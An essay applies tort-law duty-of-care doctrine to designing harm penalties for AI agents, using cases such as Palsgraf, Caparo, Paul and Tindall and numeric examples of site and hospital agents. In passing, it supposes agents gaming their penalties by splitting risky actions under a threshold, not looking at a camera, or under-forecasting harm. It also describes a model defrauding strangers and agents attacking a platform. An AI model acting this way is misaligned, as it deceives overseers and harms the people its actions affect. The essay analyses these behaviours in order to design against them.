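By contrast, the plaintiff lost in *Bourhill v Young* (1943). John Young, a motorcyclist, sped past a stationary tram in Edinburgh, hit a car and died. Euphemia Bourhill was on the far side of the tram, about fifteen yards from the collision. She heard the crash but did not see it, and later saw blood on the road. She sued Young's estate for shock, a kind of injury for which the law has separate limits on recovery. The House of Lords held that Young had owed her no duty, because he could not reasonably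 have foreseen that his riding would injure someone where she stood. Lord Wright reasoned, much as Cardozo had, that Bourhill could not base her claim on a wrong to somebody else.

### How broadly to describe the class

The board owed Haley a duty because it could foresee that blind people as a class would use the pavement. It did not need to know that he existed. This makes the duty workable, because careless people rarely know whom they are about to injure, but the result can depend on how a judge describes the class.

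Whether Palsgraf's injury was foreseeable depends on how she is described. It is easy to foresee an injury to a passenger on a platform where guards are bundling people onto a moving train, but hard to foresee one to a person standing at some distance from a harmless-looking parcel, and she was both. Bourhill can likewise be described as a pedestrian near a speeding motorcycle or as a woman shielded from it by a tram. According to *Foreseeability Conventions*, critics have complained for a century or more that a judge can call almost any consequence foreseeable or unforeseeable by choosing how to describe it.

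*What is a Tort?* argues that liability does not depend on having wronged the particular plaintiff, using the example of a builder working near a building that seems to belong only to Alma. He investigates the title so thoroughly that it is extremely unlikely that anyone else owns a share. He then carelessly destroys the building, and it turns out that Bessie was a co-owner. It seems clear that he must compensate her as well as Alma. One could say that Bessie was foreseeable under the description "an owner of that building", whoever that might be, but the article rejects this as strained.

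A designer can accept the broad description without settling that argument. If the list of protected parties includes "whoever owns the building", the agent counts the building's value whether Alma owns all of it or half.

The description matters again when consent is involved. In a companion example, a developer wants to destroy a house to make way for a shopping center. Abelard, the only apparent owner, agrees, but a hidden co-owner, Baldwin, has not. *What is a Tort?* treats the developer as justified in going ahead, since reasonable inquiry would not have revealed Baldwin. An agent that ignored the whole loss because Abelard consented would also go ahead. A more cautious agent would count a small part of the loss, in proportion to the chance that a hidden co-owner exists, and would still usually go ahead.

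### Where American courts stand

The Restatement (Third), which takes foreseeability out of the duty question, is closer to Andrews. Under its section 7, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care. A judge may exempt a class of cases only by identifying a principle or policy that justifies the exception.

Arizona and Wisconsin, like Iowa and Nebraska, have removed foreseeability from the question of duty, partly because judges often misuse the concept at that stage, as Abungu explains. New Mexico did the same in 2014, in a case about a truck that crashed through the front of a medical clinic in a shopping center and killed three people. A judge there can no longer end such a case by finding that the crash was unforeseeable, but the shopping center can still argue to a jury that it took reasonable care.

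Most states still consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists. Cardi (2011), in *The Hidden Legacy of Palsgraf*, reviewed the case law of every American jurisdiction and found foreseeability "nearly ubiquitous", often as the most important factor. In roughly equal numbers, courts asked whether the defendant could foresee the harm, harm to this plaintiff, or the risk, or referred to foreseeability in general. Most examined the plaintiff's particular injury. Others asked whether the injury belonged to a foreseeable class of risk, which often led them back to the facts of the case. Only a handful consistently ruled on broad categories. Abungu thinks little has changed since, although a few more states have dropped foreseeability from the duty analysis.

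Cardi's findings limit what a designer can borrow from court rulings. When a court rules that a particular defendant could not have foreseen a particular plaintiff on the facts of the case, a designer learns little about whom an agent should protect in a different place. Broad categorical rulings are more useful, but they are the least common.

### A fixed category for autonomous agents

Abungu proposes such a category for injuries that autonomous agents cause. Judges would treat any personal injury to anyone as foreseeable if it resulted from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an agent the defendant developed.

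The proposal would matter most in states such as New York, where, according to Abungu, judges look closely at the facts before finding a duty. If the hospital agent wrongly moved a cardiac patient down the surgery list, the patient's family in New York might have to show at the outset that the developer could have foreseen this particular scheduling error, and the judge might dismiss the claim if they could not. Under Abungu's rule, they would need to show only that the patient suffered a personal injury of the listed kind, which excludes purely financial loss. A jury would then consider whether the developer had been careless and whether the harm was too remote. In Oregon, where courts in effect presume foreseeability at the duty stage, the rule would change nothing.

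California's attorney general has called a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). However, the state's November suit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

Esper and Keating argue that any duty ignoring foreseeability asks more of people than consideration for others can justify. They add that it makes nobody safer, because people can't take precautions against something they can't anticipate. Abungu replies that the jury would still consider foreseeability when it decides breach and proximate cause. The wider duty also has aims besides precaution, since injured people need access to compensation, and developers might respond to it by building more transparent models.

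Abungu's first reply, that developers would still have a good defence against claims for injuries they could not have foreseen, is convincing. But it weakens the suggestion about transparent models. The more easily developers can win at a later stage, the less reason the wider duty gives them to redesign anything. They would mainly face the cost of defending more cases.

The objection is much weaker against a penalty. Adding a person to the list increases the agent's penalty only by that person's expected loss times the caring coefficient. The agent's estimate of the risk to someone nobody could have foreseen is close to zero, so including that person adds almost nothing to the penalty. A designer can therefore protect everyone from physical injury without asking the agent to do the impossible.

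### A cut-off or a sum

Let pᵢ be the chance that an action harms person i, and let Lᵢ be the loss that person would suffer. An expected-value penalty charges the agent

Σ αᵢ × pᵢ × Lᵢ,

where αᵢ is the caring coefficient and the sum runs over everyone. The simplest way to write foreseeability into this formula is a cut-off: the agent leaves out anyone whose pᵢ is below some threshold. Judges have never set a number for what a reasonable person would notice, so take 1 in 1,000 for illustration.

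The two penalties differ most when an action spreads a small risk over many people. Suppose the site agent can save 20 units by running a dusty job overnight without the extractor fans. This gives each of 10,000 people living downwind a 1 in 100,000 chance of an illness that would cost that person 500 units. With every coefficient set to 1, the expected harm is

10,000 × (1/100,000) × 500 = 50.

The agent using the sum leaves the fans on, because 50 is more than 20. The agent using the cut-off turns them off, because nobody's risk reaches 1 in 1,000 and its penalty is therefore 0. Over a hundred such nights, the expected result is ten illnesses and a loss of 5,000, but the penalty is still 0 because the agent applies the threshold to each night separately. An agent that maximises its score may well also learn to get a larger risk under the threshold by splitting one dangerous action into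 several smaller ones.

Cardozo would probably not have ignored these residents. The chance that at least one of them falls ill on a given night is about 9.5%, and a reasonable person who knew that would see a danger to the neighbourhood. A fairer translation of his rule would apply the cut-off to a class of people instead of to each person. But then the penalty depends on how the designer draws the classes:

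| How the designer groups the 10,000 residents | Chance that someone in a group falls ill | Penalty with a cut-off of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Individually | 1 in 100,000 | 0 |
| Streets of 50 | About 1 in 2,000 | 0 |
| Districts of 2,000 | About 1 in 50 | 50 |
| All together | About 1 in 10 | 50 |

The residents and the dust are the same in every row, but the result changes with how the residents are grouped. Critics make the same complaint about foreseeability. The plain sum avoids this problem because regrouping people does not change the total.

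A cut-off does have one advantage in that it excludes small probabilities, which are hard to estimate. If the agent overestimates each resident's risk by just 1 in 100,000, its total penalty rises by 50 units for harm that does not exist. With a million people on the list, the error comes to 5,000 units, and the agent may stop doing anything useful. Cardozo raised a similar worry about people when he wrote that human nature would have to change before they could be expected to foresee so much.

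Estimating total illnesses directly would be better than dropping the residents. A forecast of 0.1 illnesses a night implies about 37 a year if the fans stay off every night, and health records could show whether that is roughly right. Nobody could check a forecast that one person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling ill on one night.

Adding up losses across people is the better default for this kind of risk, although Atiq's objection to doing so also applies here. Comparing only the most heavily affected individuals favours the operator, who loses 20 units if the fans stay on, while no resident's expected loss is more than 0.005. But about once every ten nights someone will fall ill and lose 500. Each resident's expected loss is small because the agent cannot tell in advance who that will be, and it seems wrong to ignore the illness for that reason.

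### Whose foresight sets the line

Cardozo judged the parcel by "the eye of ordinary vigilance", so a guard did not have to be unusually perceptive. But Abungu notes that when courts assess breach, they also look at what the defendant actually knew or should have known at the time. On Cardozo's reasoning, a guard who had watched the passenger pack the fireworks would have owed care to people much further down the platform.

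By the same reasoning, an agent that predicts better than people do would owe care to more people. Holding it only to ordinary human foresight would be perverse. If its sensors show that a child is about to cross the site, the designer should want it to take the child into account, even if a human manager would have been asleep and missed the child.

With a threshold, however, better prediction can also remove people from protection. Suppose 1,000 children live near the site, and a human manager gives each of them a 1 in 5,000 chance of falling into the trench this year. The agent concludes from gate records that only 20 children take the short cut, each with a 1 in 100 chance of falling. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000, the penalty protects nobody under the manager's forecast and the 20 under the agent's. If it is 1 in 10,000, the penalty protects all 1,000 children under the manager's forecast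 but still only the 20 under the agent's, so if the agent is wrong about the other 980, they have lost their protection. Summing the chances without a threshold gives 0.2 expected falls under either forecast, and the agent's forecast also shows where to put a fence.

A cut-off can even give the agent a reason not to look. Suppose switching off the floodlights saves 3 units and a fall loses 5,000. Without checking its camera, the agent puts the chance of a fall at 1 in 2,000. The camera is free to use and would show for certain whether anyone is about to fall.

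| Penalty | Expected score without checking | Expected score after checking |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 2.9985 |
| Expected-value sum | 0.5 | 2.9985 |

Under the cut-off, an agent that doesn't check ignores the risk and keeps the full saving. If it checks, one night in 2,000 it will see someone and have to leave the lights on, so checking slightly lowers its expected score. Under the sum, the unchecked risk lowers its expected score by 2.5 units, so the agent gains by checking as long as the check itself lowers the score by less than about 2.5. Courts handle the same problem in people with the phrase "should have known", which stops a defendant from escaping liability by choosing not to look. A designer who insists on a cut-off would need a similar rule about what the agent has to check.

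If the agent produces the forecasts that determine its penalty, it can raise its score by predicting too little harm. The designer should have a separate model make the forecasts and train that model only for accuracy.

Ordinary human foresight can still set a minimum for the agent's risk estimates. If the gate records contain no children because the site opened last week, a model that relies on them may put the risk to children near zero, although any site manager knows that children climb fences. The designer can set a minimum probability for such hazards and let the agent lower it only after watching the site for long enough.

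## Which kinds of loss the duty covers

Courts also consider what kind of loss a person suffered, so someone who was foreseeably at risk may still have no claim. Suppose a lorry driver leaving the building site carelessly hits a cyclist, and the crash blocks the road for the afternoon. The driver could have foreseen that a crash would injure the cyclist, horrify a parent riding behind and keep customers away from the café opposite. The cyclist can sue in negligence for the injury. In England the parent can sue for a recognised psychiatric illness but not for grief, and the café owner can't sue for the lost sales.

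### The search for a single test

English judges spent much of the twentieth century looking for a single test for when a duty of care exists, starting from *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932). Mrs Donoghue said that a bottle of ginger beer a friend had bought her contained the remains of a snail and made her ill. She had no contract with the manufacturer, but the House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes its consumers a duty of care. Lord Atkin reasoned that people must take reasonable care not to injure their neighbours, and he defined a neighbour as anyone "so closely and directly affected by my act" that I ought to have them in mind when I act.

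That definition requires closeness as well as foresight, but later judges relied mostly on foresight. In *Anns v Merton London Borough Council* (1978), leaseholders of flats with cracked walls and sloping floors sued the council, which had power to inspect the foundations during building. Lord Wilberforce set out a two-stage test. A duty arose provisionally if the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and the judge then considered whether public policy gave any reason to exclude or limit it.

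Foreseeability is easy to establish, so under *Anns* policy was nearly the only limit on liability. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), the UK Supreme Court recalled that judges after *Anns* had struggled to contain liability, particularly for financial loss. The House of Lords overruled *Anns* in July 1990, classing the cost of repairing a defective building as purely financial loss.

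Earlier in 1990 the same court had decided *Caparo Industries v Dickman*. Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, a maker of electrical equipment, and then taken the company over. It sued Fidelity's auditors, claiming they had approved accounts that made the company look healthier than it was. Lord Bridge named three requirements for a duty of care. The defendant must have been able to foresee the harm, the relationship between the two sides must be close enough to count as "proximity", and imposing a duty must be "fair, just and reasonable" in the circumstances. The court held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty, because a company audit is meant to let the shareholders as a body supervise the directors, not to help anyone pick investments.

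Lord Bridge also pointed out that it is always necessary to say what kind of damage a duty covers, as well as who owes it to whom. Even if auditors did owe each shareholder a duty, he reasoned, it might protect the value of the shares the shareholder already held, but it could not cover money the same shareholder lost by buying more.

He warned that proximity and fairness were little more than "convenient labels" and told judges to reason from established categories. Many still applied the three requirements as a test for almost thirty years, and Elizabeth Robinson nearly lost her case as a result. In July 2008, two police officers tried to arrest a suspected drug dealer on a shopping street in Huddersfield. The suspect struggled, and the three men knocked over Robinson, who was 76 and had just walked past, and fell on top of her. The Court of Appeal held that the officers owed her no duty.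 It thought a duty would rarely be fair in such police work, and that the public would prefer to see the police taking dealers off the street.

The Supreme Court ruled for Robinson. Lord Reed explained that there is no *Caparo* test. Where earlier decisions have established a duty, such as the one motorists owe other road users, a judge applies them without asking again whether the duty is fair, because fairness was one of the reasons for recognising it. In a new kind of case, the judge looks for the closest analogies before weighing whether a duty would be just and reasonable. Robinson's case was not new, because the officers' own actions had foreseeably caused her physical injury.

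Goudkamp and Nolan (2023), in *Robinson v. Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police*, welcome this approach. They object that the Court of Appeal had left almost no room for precedent and had cited no evidence of what the public would prefer. They also list the main settled categories in which there is usually no duty: failures to help, purely financial loss, and mental harm caused by somebody else's injury.

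A designer has a further reason to settle the categories of loss in advance. If an agent decides before each action whether it would be fair to count someone's injury, it will score higher whenever it decides against counting the injury, because it avoids the penalty.

Singapore kept a single test for every kind of loss. In *Spandeck Engineering (S) Pte Ltd v Defence Science & Technology Agency* (2007), a building contractor accused the agency that certified its payments of undervaluing its work. The Singapore Court of Appeal held that a judge should first check that the harm was foreseeable, then look for proximity, and then consider whether policy rules out a duty, using earlier cases as a guide at each step. The contractor's loss was purely financial, and the court refused to exclude such losses as a class. Its claim still failed because its contract already sent such disputes to arbitration.

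A year later the court applied the same test to psychiatric injury. According to *The Promise of Universality*, the court restated the ideal of a single test but conceded that proximity would depend heavily on the facts of each case. Judges therefore follow the same steps in every case, but the test doesn't give them a way to compare a lost profit with a broken leg.

### Financial loss without injury or damage

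Lawyers call a loss purely economic if it doesn't follow from injury to the claimant's own body or property. In the 1973 English case *Spartan Steel v Martin*, contractors digging up a road cut the power cable to a steelworks. The owners lost £368 through damage to the metal in the furnace, £400 in profit on that metal, and £1,767 in profit on four further melts they couldn't carry out during the power cut. The Court of Appeal awarded them the first two sums but refused the third as purely economic, although all of the loss was foreseeable and came from the same careless digging.

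The usual explanation is the fear of indeterminate liability. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit report, and an outside lender lost money relying on it. Judge Cardozo rejected the lender's negligence claim because he feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Unlike a falling scaffold, which can hit only the people beneath it, a false figure can cause losses of any size to any number of strangers who rely on it.

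The same rule applies to actions. The US Supreme Court held in *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927) that a dry dock that had damaged a steamboat's propeller was not liable to the boat's charterers for their loss of its use. The main English exception covers a defendant who has taken on responsibility for protecting a particular person from financial loss, as an adviser may do for a client.

Unlimited liability would also be lopsided. An auditor earns nothing from the outside investors who benefit from an accurate report, but would have to compensate every investor misled by a mistake. Some auditors would therefore charge far more and others would give up the work, even if their reports did more good than harm.

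The law gives no remedy for some economic losses, even when someone causes them on purpose. In 1410 two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a rival whose new school had forced down their fees, and the court held that they had suffered a loss but no legal wrong. Similarly, a builder may underbid a competitor even though he knows whose income will fall. If that were a wrong, every business would need its rivals' permission to improve, and customers would be worse off. The freedom to compete doesn't extend to lying, because deceiving someone out of money is a separate wrong, the tort of deceit.

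The fear of indeterminate liability is a poor reason to leave losses out of a penalty, since an agent pays no damages. The point about competition is much more useful to a designer because it concerns what people are entitled to do to each other.

### Shock at another person's injury

Someone who becomes ill after seeing another person hurt also faces special limits. The California Supreme Court relaxed them in *Dillon v. Legg* (1968). A driver had killed a young girl crossing the road in front of her mother and sister. Under the existing rule, only people the car had endangered could sue for shock. The sister might have been close enough to qualify, but the mother, a few yards further away, was not. The court let the mother's claim proceed and told judges to consider whether a claimant was near the accident, saw or heard it happen, and was closely related to the victim.

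In *Dillon*, the court treated these factors as guides to whether the shock was foreseeable. In 1989 the same court made them fixed requirements, and a mother who reached the scene just after a car had hit her son lost her claim.

The leading English case, *Alcock v Chief Constable of South Yorkshire Police* (1992), followed the crush at the Hillsborough football stadium, which had by then killed 95 people. Ten of their relatives and friends took claims for psychiatric illness to the House of Lords, and all ten lost. A claimant had to have a close tie of love and affection with a victim, be present at the accident or its immediate aftermath, and perceive it directly. One man had been in the stadium where his two brothers died, but he lost because he had not proved that they were close. Neither watching the disaster live on television nor identifying a son's body in the mortuary counted as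 being present.

The next question was whether these rules extend to deaths from illness. In *Paul and another v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (2024), two girls, aged 12 and 9, were out shopping with their father when he collapsed in the street and died of a heart attack. Both girls developed psychiatric illnesses. About 14 months earlier, a hospital had treated their father for chest pain and sent him home without the scan that the girls said would have revealed his heart disease. The UK Supreme Court rejected their claim and those of two other families by six votes to one.

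The majority held that a relative must have witnessed an accident, meaning an unexpected event that causes injury, or a risk of it, by violent external means. An accident happens at a definite time and place, so it is usually clear who was there. Watching one is distressing even if the victim escapes. When a car comes at a mother and her child, she can hardly separate her fear for the child from her fear for herself, which the law already compensates. An illness, by contrast, may develop over minutes or weeks and poses no danger to the person watching.

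Judges and academics have both criticised these lines. In a later Hillsborough case, Lord Hoffmann said that in this area "the search for principle was called off in *Alcock*". Lord Burrows, who dissented in *Paul*, would have treated the father's death as the relevant event. He objected that the majority's rule excludes the families of patients in virtually every case of medical negligence. Leitch argues in *Accidents, Crises, and Events in the Supreme Court* that earlier cases did not require an accident and that the concept is less certain than the majority believed.

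The Supreme Court replied to Lord Hoffmann that practical considerations have always influenced these limits, and that judges still have to decide which differences between cases matter. It also argued that changing the limits would create new unfairness. If a daughter could recover for seeing her father's heart attack, it would be hard to explain why a mother who identified her child's mutilated body after a road accident could not.

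This is a good argument for drawing a line somewhere but a weak one for drawing it here, since the result in *Paul* would be just as hard to explain to the two girls. A court has to accept some arbitrariness because it must either award damages or refuse them. An agent does not face that choice, so it can give a relative's likely distress whatever weight the evidence supports, whether the cause is a car accident or a missed diagnosis.

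Suppose a hospital agent can order an extra scan that costs 35 units. Without the scan, the patient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an avoidable death. The designer counts that death as a loss of 30,000 units, so the expected loss is 30. An agent that counts only the patient's loss skips the scan. An agent that also counts a loss of 5,000 units for each of the patient's two daughters calculates an expected loss of 40 and orders it.

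One of the majority's reasons does apply to such an agent. According to the Supreme Court's summary of the case, a doctor's responsibilities do not extend to shielding the family from watching a relative die. A patient may want to die at home even if the children would find it harrowing. An agent that gave the children's distress full weight might steer the patient towards a hospital bed. The designer can avoid this by having the agent ignore relatives' distress about choices that are the patient's to make, but still count distress that better care would have prevented.

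### A duty for fraud and abuse by AI models

The gaps in the duty of care matter more once software can defraud people. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan considers developers who carelessly release a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model behind today's chatbots and agents. In one example, a user tells a model to keep an online business profitable, and the model defrauds a stranger to do so. The developer seems plainly at fault if it never tested for this. But the stranger's loss is purely economic, so under the ordinary rule the developer owed no duty to prevent it.

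Ramakrishnan illustrates the oddity with a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. One parrot escapes and starts making plausible remarks about the market, and a listener buys shares and loses money. Nobody would expect the trader to pay, but under the ordinary rule the developer of the fraudulent model doesn't have to pay either. Victims of other harms are in a similar position. A child may suffer severe distress after a model talks to them in a sexualised way, yet not fit any of the categories in which negligence law compensates distress. A shopper wrongly locked in as a suspected thief by a security system may have no claim in negligence against the system's developer.

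A general duty not to cause financial loss or distress would go too far. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in 2025, some users compared their grief to losing a person, and such a duty could have made the company liable to them. Even a duty limited to fraud would be too wide if it applied to everyone, because it would expose a programming teacher to a lawsuit whenever a former pupil turned to online crime.

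Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a duty specific to AI developers. They would have to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a comparable human did them, such as fraud or the outrageous infliction of emotional distress. One of his grounds is that many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, although he admits that victims could seldom show they relied on those promises. He also thinks that most people would already regard this as a strong moral duty, and he notes that people who deal with a persuasive model depend on its developer's care.

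His last ground seems the best because it explains why the developer differs from the programming teacher. The developer made the agent, including its disposition to commit fraud. A 2023 New York case gives this ground some support. The state's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank over money that its employee had obtained by fraud, and stressed that the bank knew or should have known that this employee might do so. A developer has a closer connection to its model than a bank has to someone it hired.

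The proposal is about who should compensate the victim, but a designer can also use it to distinguish between financial losses by how the agent caused them. This would separate a fraud victim's loss from an outbid competitor's, even if each lost £8,000.

### Limiting the penalty to certain interests

A value function gives one total for everything a party can expect, so a penalty built on it counts a rival's lost sale as readily as a broken leg. To follow the courts, a designer would have to split each party's expected losses by the interest affected:

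Σᵢ αᵢ × Σₖ wₖ × Lᵢₖ,

where αᵢ is party i's caring coefficient, Lᵢₖ is that party's expected loss of kind k, and wₖ is the weight on that kind of loss. The courts' categories roughly correspond to a weight of 1 for bodily safety and property, and 0 for income and distress. Money lost as a result of an injury would still count, so the penalty would cover the wages a worker misses while a broken leg heals.

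With these weights, an agent can compete. Suppose an agent prepares bids for a building firm. A rival whose costs are £92,000 has offered to do a job for £100,000 and will otherwise win it. The agent can win by bidding £95,000, which would cost the rival £8,000 in profit and save the client £5,000. With every caring coefficient set to 1, the agent's score for bidding depends on the penalty and on its own firm's costs:

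| What the agent counts besides its own firm's profit | Score if its firm's costs are £90,000 | Score if they are £94,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's losses, but not their gains | −3,000 | −7,000 |
| Everyone's losses and gains | 2,000 | −2,000 |
| Only losses of bodily safety and property | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The penalty in the top row, which works like Alamdari and colleagues' losses-only formula, stops the agent bidding even when its firm can do the job more cheaply than the rival. Like unlimited liability for auditors, it is lopsided, because it counts the rival's loss but not the client's saving. Counting gains as well would permit the bid in that case, but the agent would need to know the rival's costs, which competitors normally keep secret. Leaving out lost profits removes the need for that information.

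The agent also becomes free to say no. Suppose a cable supplier believes it has a 60% chance of an order that would earn it £1,000. If the agent declines, the supplier's expected income falls by £600, and a penalty on all losses would count that £600 against the agent. If the supplier felt certain of the order, the penalty would count the full £1,000, so people could gain influence over the agent by expecting more from it. The same applies to a user who is upset that an agent won't help with something.

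But the courts' categories leave out a great deal of real harm. Suppose the agent on the building site is about to dig near a power cable like the one in *Spartan Steel*. It has a 50% chance of cutting the cable, which a £600 survey would prevent. If the agent counts only the £768 that the steelworks could recover in court, the expected loss is £384, and it digs without a survey. If it counts the full loss of £2,535, the expected loss is about £1,268, and it pays for the survey. The full figure may be too high, since the steelworks might make up some of the lost production later. Even if the steelworks made up half of the £1,767 it could not recover in court, the expected loss would be about £826, which is still more than the survey costs.

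Individual workers can lose out in the same way. An agent might save its operator £50 by cancelling a shift at an hour's notice, while the worker loses £120 in wages. A penalty limited to bodily safety and property would not count that loss. The worker may have a claim under an employment contract, but this penalty gives the agent no reason to respect that claim. The penalty also does not discourage the agent from collecting a debt by sending the debtor true but frightening messages all night.

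When a fraudster persuades someone to hand over the savings in their bank account, negligence law treats the loss as purely economic, though a designer might assume that "property" covers those savings. An agent whose penalty followed the courts closely could therefore defraud people without lowering its score.

A better penalty would still count lost income and distress, and would exempt only losses that come from fair competition or from declining a request the agent had no duty to grant. The agent could then outbid the rival and turn down the cable supplier without penalty, but it would have to count the steelworks' lost production, the worker's wages and the debtor's fear. If it won the building job by lying about the rival's safety record, the rival's £8,000 loss would count in full.

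This rule is harder to apply than a list of protected interests, because someone has to judge whether the agent competed fairly. As with forecasts of harm, a separate model should make that judgement, and people should check a sample of its decisions. When the model is unsure, it could count part of the loss. For example, if it put the chance that a bid was dishonest at 25%, the agent's penalty for the rival's £8,000 loss would be £2,000.

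## Failing to help and special relationships

In common-law countries, the general rule is that people must avoid injuring strangers but need not rescue them. A strong swimmer who sees a stranger drowning in a lake can usually walk on without breaching any duty of care. Lawyers call such a failure to act an omission. Suppose the agent sees on a camera that a passer-by has collapsed on the pavement outside the building site. If the agent's penalty followed the general rule, it would not penalise the agent for leaving the passer-by there.

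Lord Hoffmann defended the rule that people generally have no duty to rescue in *Stovin v Wise*, a 1996 House of Lords case. He argued that a duty to rescue restricts people's freedom more than a duty to be careful in what they choose to do. He also thought that when many people could have helped, each can fairly ask why the law should pick on them. The first argument is weaker for an AI agent, which has no freedom of its own to protect, though helping still uses its operator's resources. The second is also weaker, because designers can decide in advance which agent responds.

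### Worse than what?

It can be hard to tell a failure to help from an act that does harm. Suppose a driver parks on a hill and forgets the handbrake, and the car rolls into another one. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police and another* (2024), the UK Supreme Court looked at the whole activity of driving to decide whether this was an act or an omission. The car would not have been on the hill without the journey, so the driver made matters worse.

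The court prefers to distinguish "making matters worse" from "failing to confer a benefit". A judge compares the actual outcome with what would have happened if the defendant had never got involved. A duty of care arises routinely if the defendant's activity left someone worse off by that comparison, and only exceptionally otherwise.

In a 1941 case, a very high tide broke a sea wall, and a public board repaired it so slowly that the land behind it stayed under water for 178 days. Competent work would have taken 14 days. The House of Lords held that the board was not liable, because the landowners would have suffered just as much if the board had never attempted the repair.

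The Court of Appeal applied the same reasoning to three fire brigades in 1997. One was liable because it switched off the sprinklers at a burning building in Hampshire, which let the fire destroy the building. A London brigade left without checking premises next to some small fires, and a West Yorkshire brigade could not find enough water to save a chapel. Neither was liable, since the owners were no worse off than if the firefighters had never come. The court thought it would be strange to hold a clumsy rescuer liable when someone who ignored the call would not be.

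### The ice on the A413

At about half past four one morning in March 2014, Martin Kendall skidded on black ice on the A413 and rolled into a ditch. He had gritted roads for ten years and knew the ice would catch other drivers, so he climbed out and waved at passing traffic to warn them. He also phoned the police. Three officers came, put out a "police slow" sign and swept up the debris, and an ambulance took Kendall to hospital. The officers asked for a gritter but did nothing else about the ice, and they took their sign with them when they left. About twenty minutes later, Carl Bird skidded on the same patch and hit Malcolm Tindall's car head-on, and both men died.

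Valerie Tindall, Malcolm's widow, argued that the police had made matters worse, because Kendall would have gone on warning drivers if they had not come. The police accepted this for the purposes of the appeal. The Supreme Court agreed that this was relevant, and held that someone who deters a rescuer can owe a duty of care to the person in danger. Sending away a man who is warning traffic is similar to switching off the sprinklers.

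The court still ruled against her unanimously. The duty arises only if the defendant knew or should have known that someone else would have helped, and nothing Kendall told the police suggested that he meant to keep warning drivers. To them "he was a victim, not a rescuer". Removing the sign did not create a duty either, since it only put drivers back in the position they would have been in if the police had never come. The court called the officers' failure a serious dereliction of their duty to the public, but that duty did not entitle the family to damages.

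A designer can use the court's comparison without its all-or-nothing test of what the police should have known. Suppose an agent directs the patrol car. It estimates that the chance of a fatal crash before the gritter arrives is 10% if nobody is there and 4% if Kendall is waving, and that there is a 20% chance he would have stayed to wave. Leaving the ice unguarded then adds 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 percentage points to the risk. If a death counts as 30,000 units, as in the hospital example, the penalty for leaving is 360 units. The agent should therefore keep the car there with its lights flashing if the loss from doing so is, say, 50 units.

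### When there is a duty to protect

The Supreme Court took its list of exceptions from two academic lawyers, Stelios Tofaris and Sandy Steel.

**Assuming responsibility.** A person who promises to protect someone, or takes on a role that involves protecting them, must take reasonable care to do so. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), a call handler assured the household of a woman having an asthma attack that an ambulance would soon arrive. It took forty minutes, she suffered brain damage, and the court held the ambulance service liable. In *Michael* (2015), a woman told a police call handler that her former partner was coming back to kill her, and he then killed her. The majority found no duty because the handler had promised only to pass the call on to another force. The site agent would assume responsibility if it told a crane driver that it would watch the trench.

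**Controlling the source of danger.** A nursery school was liable in 1955 when a three-year-old ran into the road and a lorry driver died swerving to avoid him. In *Goldman v Hargrave* (1967), lightning set fire to a landowner's tree, and he had to take care that the fire did not spread to his neighbour. The site agent would be in a similar position if lightning set fire to the timber store. The court in *Tindall* did not decide how far this exception extends to other hazards, because the police had never taken control of the ice, which was some distance from Kendall's car.

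The court treated stopping others from helping as one way of making matters worse. It disapproved a 1997 ruling that the coastguard owed no duty to a canoeing party when it sent a navy helicopter to search the wrong area. The site agent would be stopping others from helping if it wrongly told a night watchman that the trench was covered and he went home.

Creating a risk is also an ordinary case of making matters worse, but the danger may appear only later. If the site agent stacks pipes carefully and a storm loosens them overnight, the agent should still secure them or warn people.

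**Status.** Parents have a duty to protect their young children because of their status as parents. Tofaris and Steel argued that police officers' status should likewise oblige them to protect people at special risk, but the Supreme Court thought *Michael* ruled that out. On the building site, the employer owes the worker more than it owes a passer-by.

The Restatement (Third) arranges similar material in eight sections:

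| Section | What it provides | Nearest English ground |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | No duty for risks the actor did not create, unless another section applies | The general rule |
| 38 | A court may base a duty on a statute that requires the actor to protect others | None: a statutory duty is not enough by itself |
| 39 | A duty to deal with a continuing risk from earlier conduct, even careful conduct | Creating the risk |
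| 40 | A duty to protect the other party to a special relationship | Status or assuming responsibility |
| 41 | A duty to protect outsiders from the other party to a special relationship | Control |
| 42 | A duty to someone who receives a protective service | Assuming responsibility |
| 43 | A duty to outsiders whom a service to somebody else protects | Assuming responsibility |
| 44 | A duty to a helpless person whom the actor has taken charge of | Assuming responsibility |

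Section 40 lists relationships that include carrier and passenger, innkeeper and guest, school and student, and landlord and tenant. An employer must protect employees who, while at work, are in imminent danger or are helpless because of injury or illness. No section in this group specifically covers stopping others from helping, presumably because someone who does this creates a risk and so already owes ordinary care under section 7.

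### Protecting outsiders from a dangerous person

In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), prison officers had taken a group of young offenders to an island in Poole Harbour. According to the yacht company, the officers went to bed and left the boys unsupervised. Seven escaped during the night, boarded the company's yacht and damaged it. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the company a duty of care because its officers had control of the boys.

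Lord Diplock limited the duty to people with property near the place of detention that the boys were likely to steal or damage while escaping. On this view, a homeowner whom one of the boys burgled months later in another city would have no claim. The officers needed to know only that there were boats nearby and that boys trying to leave an island would want one, not who owned the yacht.

The best-known American case began in 1969, when Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he intended to kill a young woman once she returned from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. At Moore's request, the campus police briefly detained Poddar, but they decided he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her.

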